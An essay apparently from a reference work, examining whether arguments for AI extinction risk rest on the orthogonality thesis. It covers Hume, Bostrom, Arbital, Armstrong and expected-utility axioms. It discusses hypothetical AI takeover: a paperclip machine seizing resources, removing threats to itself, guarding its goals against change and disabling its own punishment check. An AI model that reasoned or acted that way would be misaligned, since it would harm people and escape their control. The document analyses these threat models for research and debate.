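# Whether AI extinction arguments need the premise that truth is neutral between goals

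## The claim that truth leaves goals open, and its place in the extinction argument

People who argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction usually assume that a machine could know a great deal and plan superbly while pursuing almost any goal. The standard example is an AI that makes paperclips, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces to work that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an AI that has the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible, becomes far more intelligent than any human, and then turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

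Suppose this machine understands people completely. It can predict what they will say and do, knows what hurts them and why they mind dying, and could write a better book on ethics than any professor. Could it still want only paperclips?

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks a superintelligent system could give the best available answers to moral questions without wanting to act on them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), by contrast, calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", arguing that they presuppose an absolute separation of intelligence from values, whereas what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

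The disputed claim is that accurate beliefs, together with skill in choosing means, do not by themselves favour or exclude any final goal. It has no settled name, but "truth-neutrality premise", or "neutrality premise" for short, is a convenient label.

### Goals, beliefs and skill

A final goal (some writers say "terminal goal") is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a means to something else. For the paperclip machine, steel wire, electricity and a working factory are instrumental goals, and paperclips are the final one. Nobody disputes that learning often changes instrumental goals. If the machine finds out that aluminium wire costs less to bend, it will seek aluminium instead. The neutrality premise concerns only final goals.

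Saying that a machine "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. Dung takes a system's goals to be, roughly, whatever motivates its behaviour or the states it tries to bring about, and favours a modest reading in which to name a system's goal is to describe a pattern in its behaviour.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which it describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Someone who flawlessly plans a pointless project has plenty of this skill, whether or not a fuller idea of reason would condemn the project.

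Decision theorists often represent an agent's goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The agent then chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

In this formula, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to action $a$ leading to outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Suppose the paperclip machine has two plans. It can run its factory as usual and make 1,000 paperclips for certain, or it can take a nearby town's electricity for the winter, with an even chance of making 3,000 paperclips or none. If $U$ is the number of paperclips, the expected utilities are 1,000 and 1,500, so the machine takes the electricity. A second machine running the same factory, with a utility function that counts heated homes, would leave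 the town alone, even though it agrees with the first on every matter of fact, including how cold the homes would get.

By convention, learning in this notation changes an agent's probabilities $P$ and leaves its utilities $U$ unchanged, which makes the neutrality premise look like a matter of notation. Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) quotes a remark by O. B. Vassend that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from revising its utilities while its probabilities stay fixed. The formula cannot settle whether real or possible minds keep the two separate.

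The claim that truth leaves goals open is much older than computers. David Hume argued in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, that people use reason to discover what is true and what causes what, but that only a passion, such as a desire or an aversion, can move them to act. In his view, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reasoning. Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in a loose sense when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that will not work.

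Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a modern view related to Hume's. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the name refers to a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. According to the thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could accompany more or less any final goal, so an extremely intelligent AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom gives several arguments for the thesis, and he holds that Hume's view can support it but that it doesn't depend on Hume's view.

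Instrumental convergence is the companion claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes the agent's survival, the protection of its final goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the usual statement conflates the claim that these means would be useful for a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents would actually pursue them.

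### The extinction argument in two premises

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for extinction risk in a form short enough to show what each part contributes. Slightly reworded, it goes:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

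In this literature, superintelligence means an intellect that far outperforms humans in practically every field that matters to them, and the existential risk is human extinction. Müller and Cannon set out the argument to attack it, since they think "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. Häggström defends the argument against them but accepts that their version captures an important part of how researchers think about the danger. He traces the first premise to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. He credits the second to Bostrom's 2012 paper, though it appeared less explicitly in a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in the study of AI risk.

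To get from the loss of control in the first premise to a risk of extinction, the argument must add that the machine's goals may be bad for people. Lacking control is not always bad. Children do not control their parents, and most of them do well under that arrangement. Müller and Cannon mention the futurist Ray Kurzweil as someone who expects AI to overtake human intelligence and looks forward to what follows.

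The second premise, neutrality, blocks an optimistic reply to the argument. An optimist can grant that superintelligence is coming and that nobody will be able to control it, but still hold that a machine which understood everything would understand why human lives matter and act accordingly. This amounts to saying that a full grasp of the truth favours some final goals or rules others out. If any level of intelligence can go with any goals, then a machine's intelligence and its knowledge of people don't guarantee that it will spare them. The argument needs some such premise because, as Müller and Cannon observe, an ethical superintelligence would pose no existential risk, unless ending the human species were itself the most ethical course, in which case "risk" would probably be the wrong word.

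The same step appears in arguments that begin from the pursuit of power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* first considers whether agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power. It then names the orthogonality thesis as a further premise in the argument for catastrophe. This means that training a system to reason very well about means does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good, or that it will dislike power for its own sake. Other forms of the argument, such as Joe Carlsmith's six-premise version, which Thorstad examines, rely more on how hard it is to build a system with the goals its makers intended.

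The two-premise form is incomplete, because an AI with a strange goal would not necessarily kill people. The paperclip machine has no final goal that concerns people. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post that presents Müller and Cannon's paper, gives the inference that a superintelligence might have a goal, "instrumental or final", at odds with human existence. The word "instrumental" is important here, because people use land, metal and electricity that could go into paperclips, and they might try to switch the machine off. Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to fill this gap. He argues that even an AI whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. The second premise therefore allows for a goal that has no place for people, and instrumental convergence explains why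 an agent with such a goal might harm them.

### Three versions of the premise

The orthogonality thesis is the closest claim to the neutrality premise that has an established name. As Bostrom words it, the thesis says only that knowledge and skill do not *exclude* any final goal, which leaves open whether they *favour* some goals over others. He explains in a note that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states more explicitly that the thesis requires at least one suitable agent to exist somewhere in the whole space of possible designs, not that every design would accept every goal.

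Many readers have taken the name to mean more than this. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* summarises Bostrom's thesis as the idea that final goals and levels of intelligence are independent of each other, then defends a narrower claim. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "orthogonal" invites the reading "uncorrelated", which is far stronger than "possible in any combination". The post mentions an informal poll that asked what the thesis implies about intelligence and final goals. In it, 14 of 16 people chose the option that there is no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll with a differently worded question, 10 of 13 picked options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the wording clearly affected the answers, which itself suggests that people easily confuse the two readings.

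The neutrality premise has three versions worth keeping apart:

- *The possibility version*: for almost any final goal, an agent with any level of knowledge and skill could exist that pursues it.
- *The tendency version*: gaining knowledge and skill does not make some final goals more likely than others.
- *The stability version*: an agent with ideal knowledge would keep whatever final goal it had.

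The possibility version includes "almost" to allow for a few exceptions. Arbital gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd at once, which no agent could do because the goal contradicts itself. Bostrom's example is a mind with a strong desire to be stupid, which would probably not stay intelligent for long.

An invented case shows how the versions differ. A laboratory builds 100 AI systems, all fairly ignorant. A quarter have the final goal of making paperclips, a quarter want to compute pi, a quarter want to count sand, and a quarter want people to live well. All of them then study until they know everything, including human psychology. The table gives three possible outcomes.

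| What happens as the systems learn | Paperclips | Pi | Sand | Human welfare | Systems that changed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | – |
| They drift towards human welfare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 60 |
| They swap goals in no particular direction | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 60 |
| They all keep their goals | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

If the systems drift towards human welfare, the possibility version is still true, since five fully informed machines still have paperclips as their only goal. The tendency version is false, because learning has made one goal much more common and the other three much rarer. Dung can therefore say that a superintelligence might be *very likely* to have morally good goals without strictly contradicting Bostrom's thesis, although such a result would go against the thesis's spirit and undermine the argument for extinction risk.

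If the systems swap goals in no particular direction, the tendency version holds. Fifteen systems give up paperclips and fifteen others take them up, and the same happens with the other goals, so each goal is exactly as common with full knowledge as it was before. But the stability version is false, because 60 of the 100 systems have not kept the goal they started with. All three versions hold in the laboratory only when every system keeps its goal.

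All three versions differ slightly from the claim that knowledge and goals are uncorrelated. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, as Bostrom notes, and an agent may not acquire knowledge it cannot use. If no system in the laboratory ever changed its goal, but the sand counters stopped studying once they could count well enough, the best-informed machines would include no sand counters. The claim of no correlation would then be false, but the tendency version would still be true because it is about how gaining knowledge affects an agent's goals.

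The differences between the three versions also matter for anyone who denies the premise. Arbital describes an opposing view on which an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life instead. If every possible AI with enough knowledge would do this, all three versions are false, and so is the second premise of the extinction argument. If most would but a few would not, the tendency and stability versions are false but the possibility version is true, and someone might build a machine that knows everything about people and still goes on making paperclips.

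## The case that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Defenders of the neutrality premise mostly argue for its possibility version, and their oldest argument for it comes from Hume.

### Hume's argument

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds: working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and working out what causes what. He thinks neither kind gets anyone to act unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Someone who learns that fire burns keeps away from it because they dislike pain. If they were indifferent to both fire and pain, learning that one causes the other would not change what they did.

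Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a desire either, because that would take an opposing impulse and reason supplies none. People do talk of reason overcoming anger or greed, but Hume thinks some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. If he is right, someone who understands another person's pain and wants to relieve it already had such a desire, and a machine could have the same understanding without the desire.

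Hume also argues that a passion can't be false, because it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, as a belief does. He thinks being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so no fact can contradict it. On this view, no discovery could show the paperclip machine's goal to be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* raises a difficulty for this reasoning. On Hume's own theory of causation, nobody can know without experience what causes what, so he cannot rule out in advance that some belief produces a desire by itself. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he even seems to accept that beliefs about future pleasure and pain produce motives. This makes him a poor authority on what every possible mind must be like. But it only slightly weakens the possibility version, because if only experience can show which beliefs produce which desires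 in a given mind, nothing guarantees that a moral belief will produce one in a machine. It weakens the tendency version more, because it leaves open that most minds that learn about suffering come to care about it.

### If Hume is wrong

Bostrom avoids much of this dispute by defining intelligence as skill in predicting and planning. A man who did not care about pain on future Tuesdays could plan flawlessly, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even though the philosopher Derek Parfit considered such a preference irrational. Bostrom also describes three ways his thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong about motivation and believing that killing is wrong always gives a person some motive not to kill.

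The machine might have the moral motive along with a stronger desire that overrides it. People experience this themselves, and nothing about high intelligence obviously prevents it. However, this defence makes the thesis less useful in an argument about extinction, because a machine with a weak motive to spare people might act on it whenever doing so barely interfered with its stronger desire. If leaving a town alone meant making ten fewer paperclips out of a billion, even a faint motive could be enough.

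A machine could also be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate, such as the belief that killing is wrong. It might still be superb at engineering, strategy and predicting what people will do. This possibility supports Bostrom's thesis, which concerns skill, but does less to support the neutrality premise, which also concerns knowledge. If "killing is wrong" is true, an agent with ideal knowledge believes it, so the stability version needs some other defence.

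Bostrom's remaining suggestion is that a machine might be built so differently from us that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs and desires. A theory about how beliefs produce desires would then not apply to it. *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong's defence of the thesis, gives a definition under which such a machine could still have goals. A system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then ice cream is among its goals. Such a system could be dangerous whether or not philosophers agreed to call its internal states beliefs.

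### Building the agent out of answers

All of these defences start from a theory of motivation. Yudkowsky and the other editors of Arbital's entry on the thesis start from engineering, and describe how to get a paperclip machine out of abilities that everyone agrees an intelligent system could have. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a great many.
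2. To do it, they would have to answer two factual questions. How many paperclips would a given plan produce? And which plan would produce a lot of them?
3. The correct answers do not depend on why anybody is asking. A system that had no interest in money could work them out equally well.
4. Now build a system that works out the answers and then carries out whichever plan comes top.

The finished machine makes paperclips without payment. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same argument with tiny titanium cubes. It argues that for every mind that could calculate how to make cubes in return for payment, there is another possible mind with those calculations "hooked right into the action system". Boredom would not stop the cube-making machine, whose actions depend only on what leads to more cubes, just as it would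 not stop a person who had to sell cubes to feed a family.

A small example shows how two such machines can differ. Suppose they share one program for predicting the results of actions, and it gives these predictions:

| | Paperclips | Happy people |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 1 |
| Action B | 2 | 8 |

The clip machine takes the action that makes the most paperclips, so it chooses A, while the welfare machine goes by the number of happy people and chooses B. They don't disagree about any facts. If asked, either machine would say that A makes more paperclips and B makes more people happy, and each could predict the other's choice.

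There are also machines in between. Let a machine value one happy person as much as $w$ paperclips. Action A is then worth $5 + w$ to it and action B is worth $2 + 8w$, so it chooses B when

$$2 + 8w > 5 + w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{3}{7}.$$

A machine with $w = 0.1$ cares about people a little but still chooses A, by 5.1 to 2.8. This is a simple example of Bostrom's overriding desire. The predictions are the same for every value of $w$, and nothing in the table determines which value a machine should use.

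Learning still affects what the machines do. If they find out that A would produce only one paperclip, both will choose B. The clip machine will choose it because B produces two. Its goal is the same as before, although someone watching might conclude that knowledge had made it kinder.

A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, will object that the table needs another column for whether A or B is the right thing to do, since that is also a fact a well-informed machine would know. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the extra column. They think the machine could ace a written exam on ethics and then go back to making cubes. Arbital adds that the paperclip machine has no rival opinion about what is good or justified, because it never uses that question to choose its actions. The construction therefore requires that a machine could know the moral answer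 without being motivated to act on it, which some moral realists deny, but it does not require every morality to be as good as any other.

### Whether the machine would be handicapped

If the construction works, it shows that a paperclip machine is possible, but the machine might still be a poor thinker. Perhaps it could keep its goal only by never reflecting on how pointless paperclips are, and this avoidance would impair the rest of its thinking. Arbital therefore defends a stronger form of the thesis, in which the machine needs no such defect and pursuing the goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.

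One objection is that good science needs curiosity, which a machine that cares only about paperclips would lack. Arbital replies that the machine would see that studying electromagnetism now leads to more paperclips later. Anyone who says the machine would neglect physics is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than it does, but a sufficiently intelligent machine would know that way too. This reply is convincing for electromagnetism, which has obvious uses in a factory, but weaker for research that nobody expects to be useful until after it is done.

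Another objection is that arguments of this sort prove too much. So many minds are possible that some very capable ones presumably believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that the sheer number of possible minds supports only the weakest version of its thesis. But it argues that goals differ from arithmetic, because getting sums wrong makes a machine's plans worse whatever it wants, while a machine that wants paperclips can still get every sum right. A machine that adds incorrectly will, for example, order the wrong amount of wire.

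Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, still thinks Yudkowsky is much too confident. In comments beneath the entry, he objects to the 99% confidence that readers were invited to register and that Yudkowsky defended, especially if the thesis means that a paperclip machine could be almost exactly as efficient as any other. He can imagine that only some goals are workable in powerful systems, perhaps only goals about the system's own sensory input. That would refute the strong form of the thesis, but it wouldn't be reassuring, because he thinks human values are much more likely to be unworkable than paperclips.

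Some people who doubt the wider case about AI risk still accept a minimal version of the thesis. In an exchange published by the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky summarised the thesis in several statements, including that intelligence "can be directed toward any compact goal" and that AIs are "not automatically nice". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and assumed that the other statements meant roughly the same. But the claim about any compact goal is stronger. If intelligence were compatible with only two final goals, human welfare and paperclips, that claim would be false, even though AIs would still not be automatically nice.

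### What a denier would have to believe

Armstrong argues for the thesis by asking what would follow if it were false. There would then be some goal G that no efficient system in the real world could have. A society that badly wanted to build such a system would fail even with a million years and huge resources. No training by reward or course of evolution could produce one. The society could not even pursue G effectively itself, because a well-organised society pursuing G would be an efficient system with that goal. Armstrong finds this last consequence especially hard to reconcile with what is known of human nature.

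Armstrong also describes ways of building a system that pursues an arbitrary goal G, starting at a human level of ability. People threatened with a gun will work hard at almost anything, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building a program with a similar structure. A simple part would check for progress toward G and punish the rest of the program if there was none, while a capable part would have avoiding punishment as its overriding goal. The whole program would then behave as though it wanted G. This seems plausible if the capable part has roughly human ability, but a far more capable one might find a way to disable the part that punishes it.

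For superhuman systems, Armstrong's best argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to an ordinary AI with goal G. Before each decision, the ordinary AI would ask the oracle what each option would lead to, then take the best one for G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent pursuing G. Yudkowsky's construction works the same way, except that one system does both the predicting and the choosing. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that nobody could build the oracle or that the connection would fail. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if only systems with certain goals could have that ability.

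A denier could answer that perhaps a system cannot get beyond a certain level of intelligence without becoming good at the confusing, informal questions that philosophers ask, and that perhaps whatever makes it good at them also makes it settle on one particular goal. The oracle would then acquire that goal while its builders were improving it, and might refuse to help with G. Nothing known rules this out, but no particular evidence supports it, and one could speculate in the same way about mathematical ability. According to Dung, a denier would need to show that a system must have specific final goals in order to have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities.

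Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligences that people might build. They might all end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence, or large categories of goals might be impossible for them to have, which he calls incompleteness. He argues that convergence is very unlikely, partly because designers who wanted a particular goal and expected their machine to drift away from it would do everything they could to prevent that. He admits that this argument works less well against incompleteness, and that his case for systems people could actually build is not a proof.

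The Effective Altruism Forum post that objected to the name "orthogonality" replies that Armstrong has refuted only an extreme form of convergence. Even if all the implausible claims he attributes to deniers are false, intelligence could still go together with certain goals most of the time. In the imaginary laboratory, for example, most systems drifted towards human welfare but a few informed paperclip machines remained. Accepting that pattern doesn't require anyone to say that such machines are impossible, or that every attempt to build one must fail.

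The reply is correct about most of Armstrong's arguments, which concern what could exist or what someone could build. His point about determined designers has some bearing on what is likely, but how much depends on how many such designers there are and how skilled they are.

### The exceptions

Bostrom mentions other exceptions besides the mind that wants to be stupid. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a very complex goal. A system may also need some intelligence to have a goal at all, because the goal has to guide its decisions, not just be stored.

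Armstrong extends the exception for wanting to be stupid to goals that refer to the agent's intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that took five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. But he allows impossible goals. He thinks an intelligent system could try to disprove a basic law of logic, even though it would never succeed.

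None of these exceptions rules out the goal of making paperclips, which is simple to describe and has nothing to do with the agent's intelligence. The limits on complexity are more of a problem for the goal of promoting human welfare, which is much harder to specify. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but that is a claim about difficulty, not about which systems are possible.

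### What the construction assumes

In the example with actions A and B, the two machines start with a finished table of predictions. A real system has to learn the table, and since it cannot investigate everything, it must choose what to study. Arbital acknowledges that this choice seems to need its own ranking, and that showing the paperclip machine to be as good a thinker as any other takes "a bit more" than separating facts from preferences. It fills the gap by appealing to instrumental convergence. General knowledge is useful for almost any goal, so both machines would study metals, electricity and human behaviour. But the paperclip machine might never learn more about what makes people happy than it needed to predict them, and the two tables would then differ. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes the same dependence of learning on needs in evolved creatures.

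There is some mathematical evidence about how far a picture of the world can be separated from a goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that receive a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another, and choose their actions accordingly. Their environment is finite, the agent can see all of it, and its rules never change. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of these goals, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate model of how the environment works. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it goes for, since this reveals which it is likelier to achieve. If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state and $\hat P$ is the reconstructed one, then

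$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and $\delta$ measures how far the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. For a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$) and an event with probability one half, the error is at most 0.1 when $n$ is 51 and at most 0.05 when $n$ is 201. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

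This supports the construction, because it means an agent can use one model of the world for many goals. However, the theorem assumes agents that are already competent at many goals. It does not show that a machine that had only ever pursued paperclips would end up with the same model as one that had only ever pursued human welfare. Agents can also do well without learning about rare events, and those that care only about the next step need not have a model that anyone could reconstruct.

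The construction also assumes that the goal keeps its meaning as the machine's model of the world improves. In the table, "paperclips" is the name of a column. A real machine needs a way to decide what belongs in that column, and may need a new one when it starts describing the world in different terms, say as fields and particles instead of objects. Armstrong sets aside the question of how a goal connects to things in the world. Arbital notes that AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for an intelligent agent, can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would be hard to adapt the design to have the goal of making real diamonds. Some goals might refer to nothing in the improved model. An agent may have reason to protect its goal from change, but it can do so only if it can tell which goal in its new terms matches the old one.

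## What consistency requires of an agent's preferences

The clip machine and the welfare machine can plan equally well for their different goals. But a machine that preferred paperclips to staples, staples to nails, and nails to paperclips could not settle on what to make, however well it predicted the results. Instrumental rationality therefore seems to rule out some preferences, and if it ruled out enough of them, it might rule out the dangerous goals too.

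### The axioms and what they leave open

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known list of such demands in 1944. It deals with lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms, which in plain words are:

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
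- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity*: if B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, then there is some gamble between A and C that it likes exactly as much as getting B for certain.
- *Independence*: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then a gamble between B and some third option C is at least as good to it as a gamble between A and C at the same odds.

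Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, where the number of outcomes is finite, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. The agent's preferences between lotteries determine the utility of each outcome. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Amsterdam lowest and one in Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 0.75. Only the zero point and the size of the units are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

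People usually cite the theorem to show that a consistent agent maximises expected utility. For the neutrality premise, the converse matters more. Take any finite list of outcomes, give each one a number in any way at all, and let an agent rank lotteries by expected utility. Its preferences will satisfy every axiom. Completeness and transitivity hold because any set of numbers has an order. Independence holds because if $u(A) \le u(B)$, then

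$$p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C) \;\le\; p\,u(B) + (1-p)\,u(C),$$

where both sides contain the same second term. For continuity, suppose $u(A) < u(B) < u(C)$. A gamble that gives A with probability

$$p = \frac{u(C)-u(B)}{u(C)-u(A)}$$

and C otherwise has an expected utility of exactly $u(B)$.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to human extinction, 4 to people living as they do now and 10 to people thriving. A gamble with a 60% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of thriving has an expected utility of 4, so the agent is indifferent between that gamble and the present. An agent with the negatives of these utilities likes extinction best and thriving least, and it also satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Any consistent agent's preferences can be reversed in this way, so the axioms cannot favour sparing people over killing them.

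The axioms are still demanding. Suppose an agent compares ten outcomes in pairs and is never indifferent. There are 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of preference, and only 3,628,800 of these, or roughly one in ten million, are transitive. But each of the ten outcomes comes first in the same number of transitive patterns, so transitivity doesn't exclude any single preference.

Continuity comes closest to restricting what an agent cares about, because it doesn't allow absolute priorities. A machine would violate it by refusing any chance of killing someone, whatever the benefit. A machine that satisfies continuity and gives a death a utility of minus one billion and an extra paperclip a utility of 1 will accept a one-in-two-billion risk of a death to get the paperclip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who feel no chance of dying is worth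 $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Continuity also forbids absolute priority for paperclips, and it lets human life have any finite weight, including none. A machine that valued each additional paperclip equally, with no limit to how many there could be, would also face the problem of unbounded value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

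The axioms don't prove that Hume was right about motivation. The philosopher David Lewis tried to use expected utility theory to show that he was, arguing that an agent whose desires had to match its beliefs about what is good would become incoherent over time. Several philosophers have since found versions of the anti-Humean view that escape this argument, and others think the argument relies on a false assumption. If they are right, an agent can consistently want whatever it believes to be good, but the axioms don't require it to.

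### Money pumps

The usual argument for transitivity is that a trader could take money from anyone who violated it. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a defence of the axioms, gives the example of someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (cups A, B and C). He can't taste a difference of one lump, so he chooses less sugar, preferring A to B and B to C. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers C to A. Suppose he is holding A and would pay a little more than a dollar for each swap to a cup he prefers.

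1. He pays 1 dollar to swap A for C.
2. He pays 1 dollar to swap C for B.
3. He pays 1 dollar to swap B for A.

He now has the cup he started with and 3 dollars less, and the trader can begin again.

This works only on someone who treats each offer as if it were the last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that an agent could look at the whole series before answering. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard pump. The drinker foresees that he would take the third offer if he got that far, so if he accepted the second, he would end up with his original cup, 3 dollars poorer. He will therefore stop after the first trade, having spent a dollar on a cup he prefers to the original.

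Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight leads the drinker into the loss. He again starts with one lump and knows in advance what the trader will propose:

1. He can pay a dollar to keep his cup, and the offers end.
2. If he refuses, he can have two lumps instead at no charge, and the offers end.
3. If he refuses again, he can have three lumps instead at no charge.

At the third offer he would take three lumps. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and he would take two. That makes the first offer a choice between one lump for a dollar and two lumps for nothing. Since he prefers one lump to two by more than a dollar, he pays, although he could have kept the same cup for nothing by refusing all three offers.

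Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He also assumes that rationality is not a matter of luck, so the drinker's preferences are defective even if he never meets such a trader. Gustafsson thinks that money pumps support completeness and independence as well, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under very general conditions, traders can also exploit agents who are especially averse or attracted to ambiguity, such as bets with unknown odds.

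Suppose all these arguments succeed. The coffee drinker can escape the money pump by reversing any one of his three preferences. His favourite then becomes one lump, two lumps or three, depending on which preference he reverses, and the money pump gives him no reason to choose one reversal over another. The same would be true if A, B and C were a world of paperclips, a world of counted sand and a world of thriving people.

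### Broome on describing outcomes

An agent accused of cyclic preferences can reply that the accuser has described its options too crudely. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. He is therefore ranking four outcomes, and the ranking has no cycle. From best to worst, they are home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing mountaineering.

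Economists and philosophers use the same device for apparent violations of independence. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of them would also prefer a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, if all the other tickets pay nothing. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and those tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes, so under independence they should not affect the choice. But getting nothing may feel worse to someone who has just turned down a certain $2,400. If "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", these preferences do not violate independence.

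Both explanations are reasonable, but the coffee drinker can copy them. He can say that one lump after refusing two is a different outcome from one lump after refusing three. Anyone can remove any cycle this way, so transitivity forbids nothing. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses the problem against followers of Hume. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but hold that some combinations are irrational, because people should want the means to their ends (a rule that Christine Korsgaard doubts can stand alone) and should satisfy axioms such as transitivity. To keep the axioms from being empty, moderates must say that some differences between outcomes don't count. Broome suggests they could either treat outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other,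 or accept finer distinctions but require people to be indifferent when a distinction gives them no reason to care. Either way, some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Gustafsson relies on a principle much like the first of these. An agent with cyclic preferences could refuse to pay the trader on the grounds that "one lump for a dollar, when I could have kept it for nothing" is worse than plain "one lump for a dollar". Gustafsson answers that rational agents must be indifferent between the two. His money pumps are supposed to test only whether preferences are consistent with each other, but they depend on this judgement about what it makes sense to care about.

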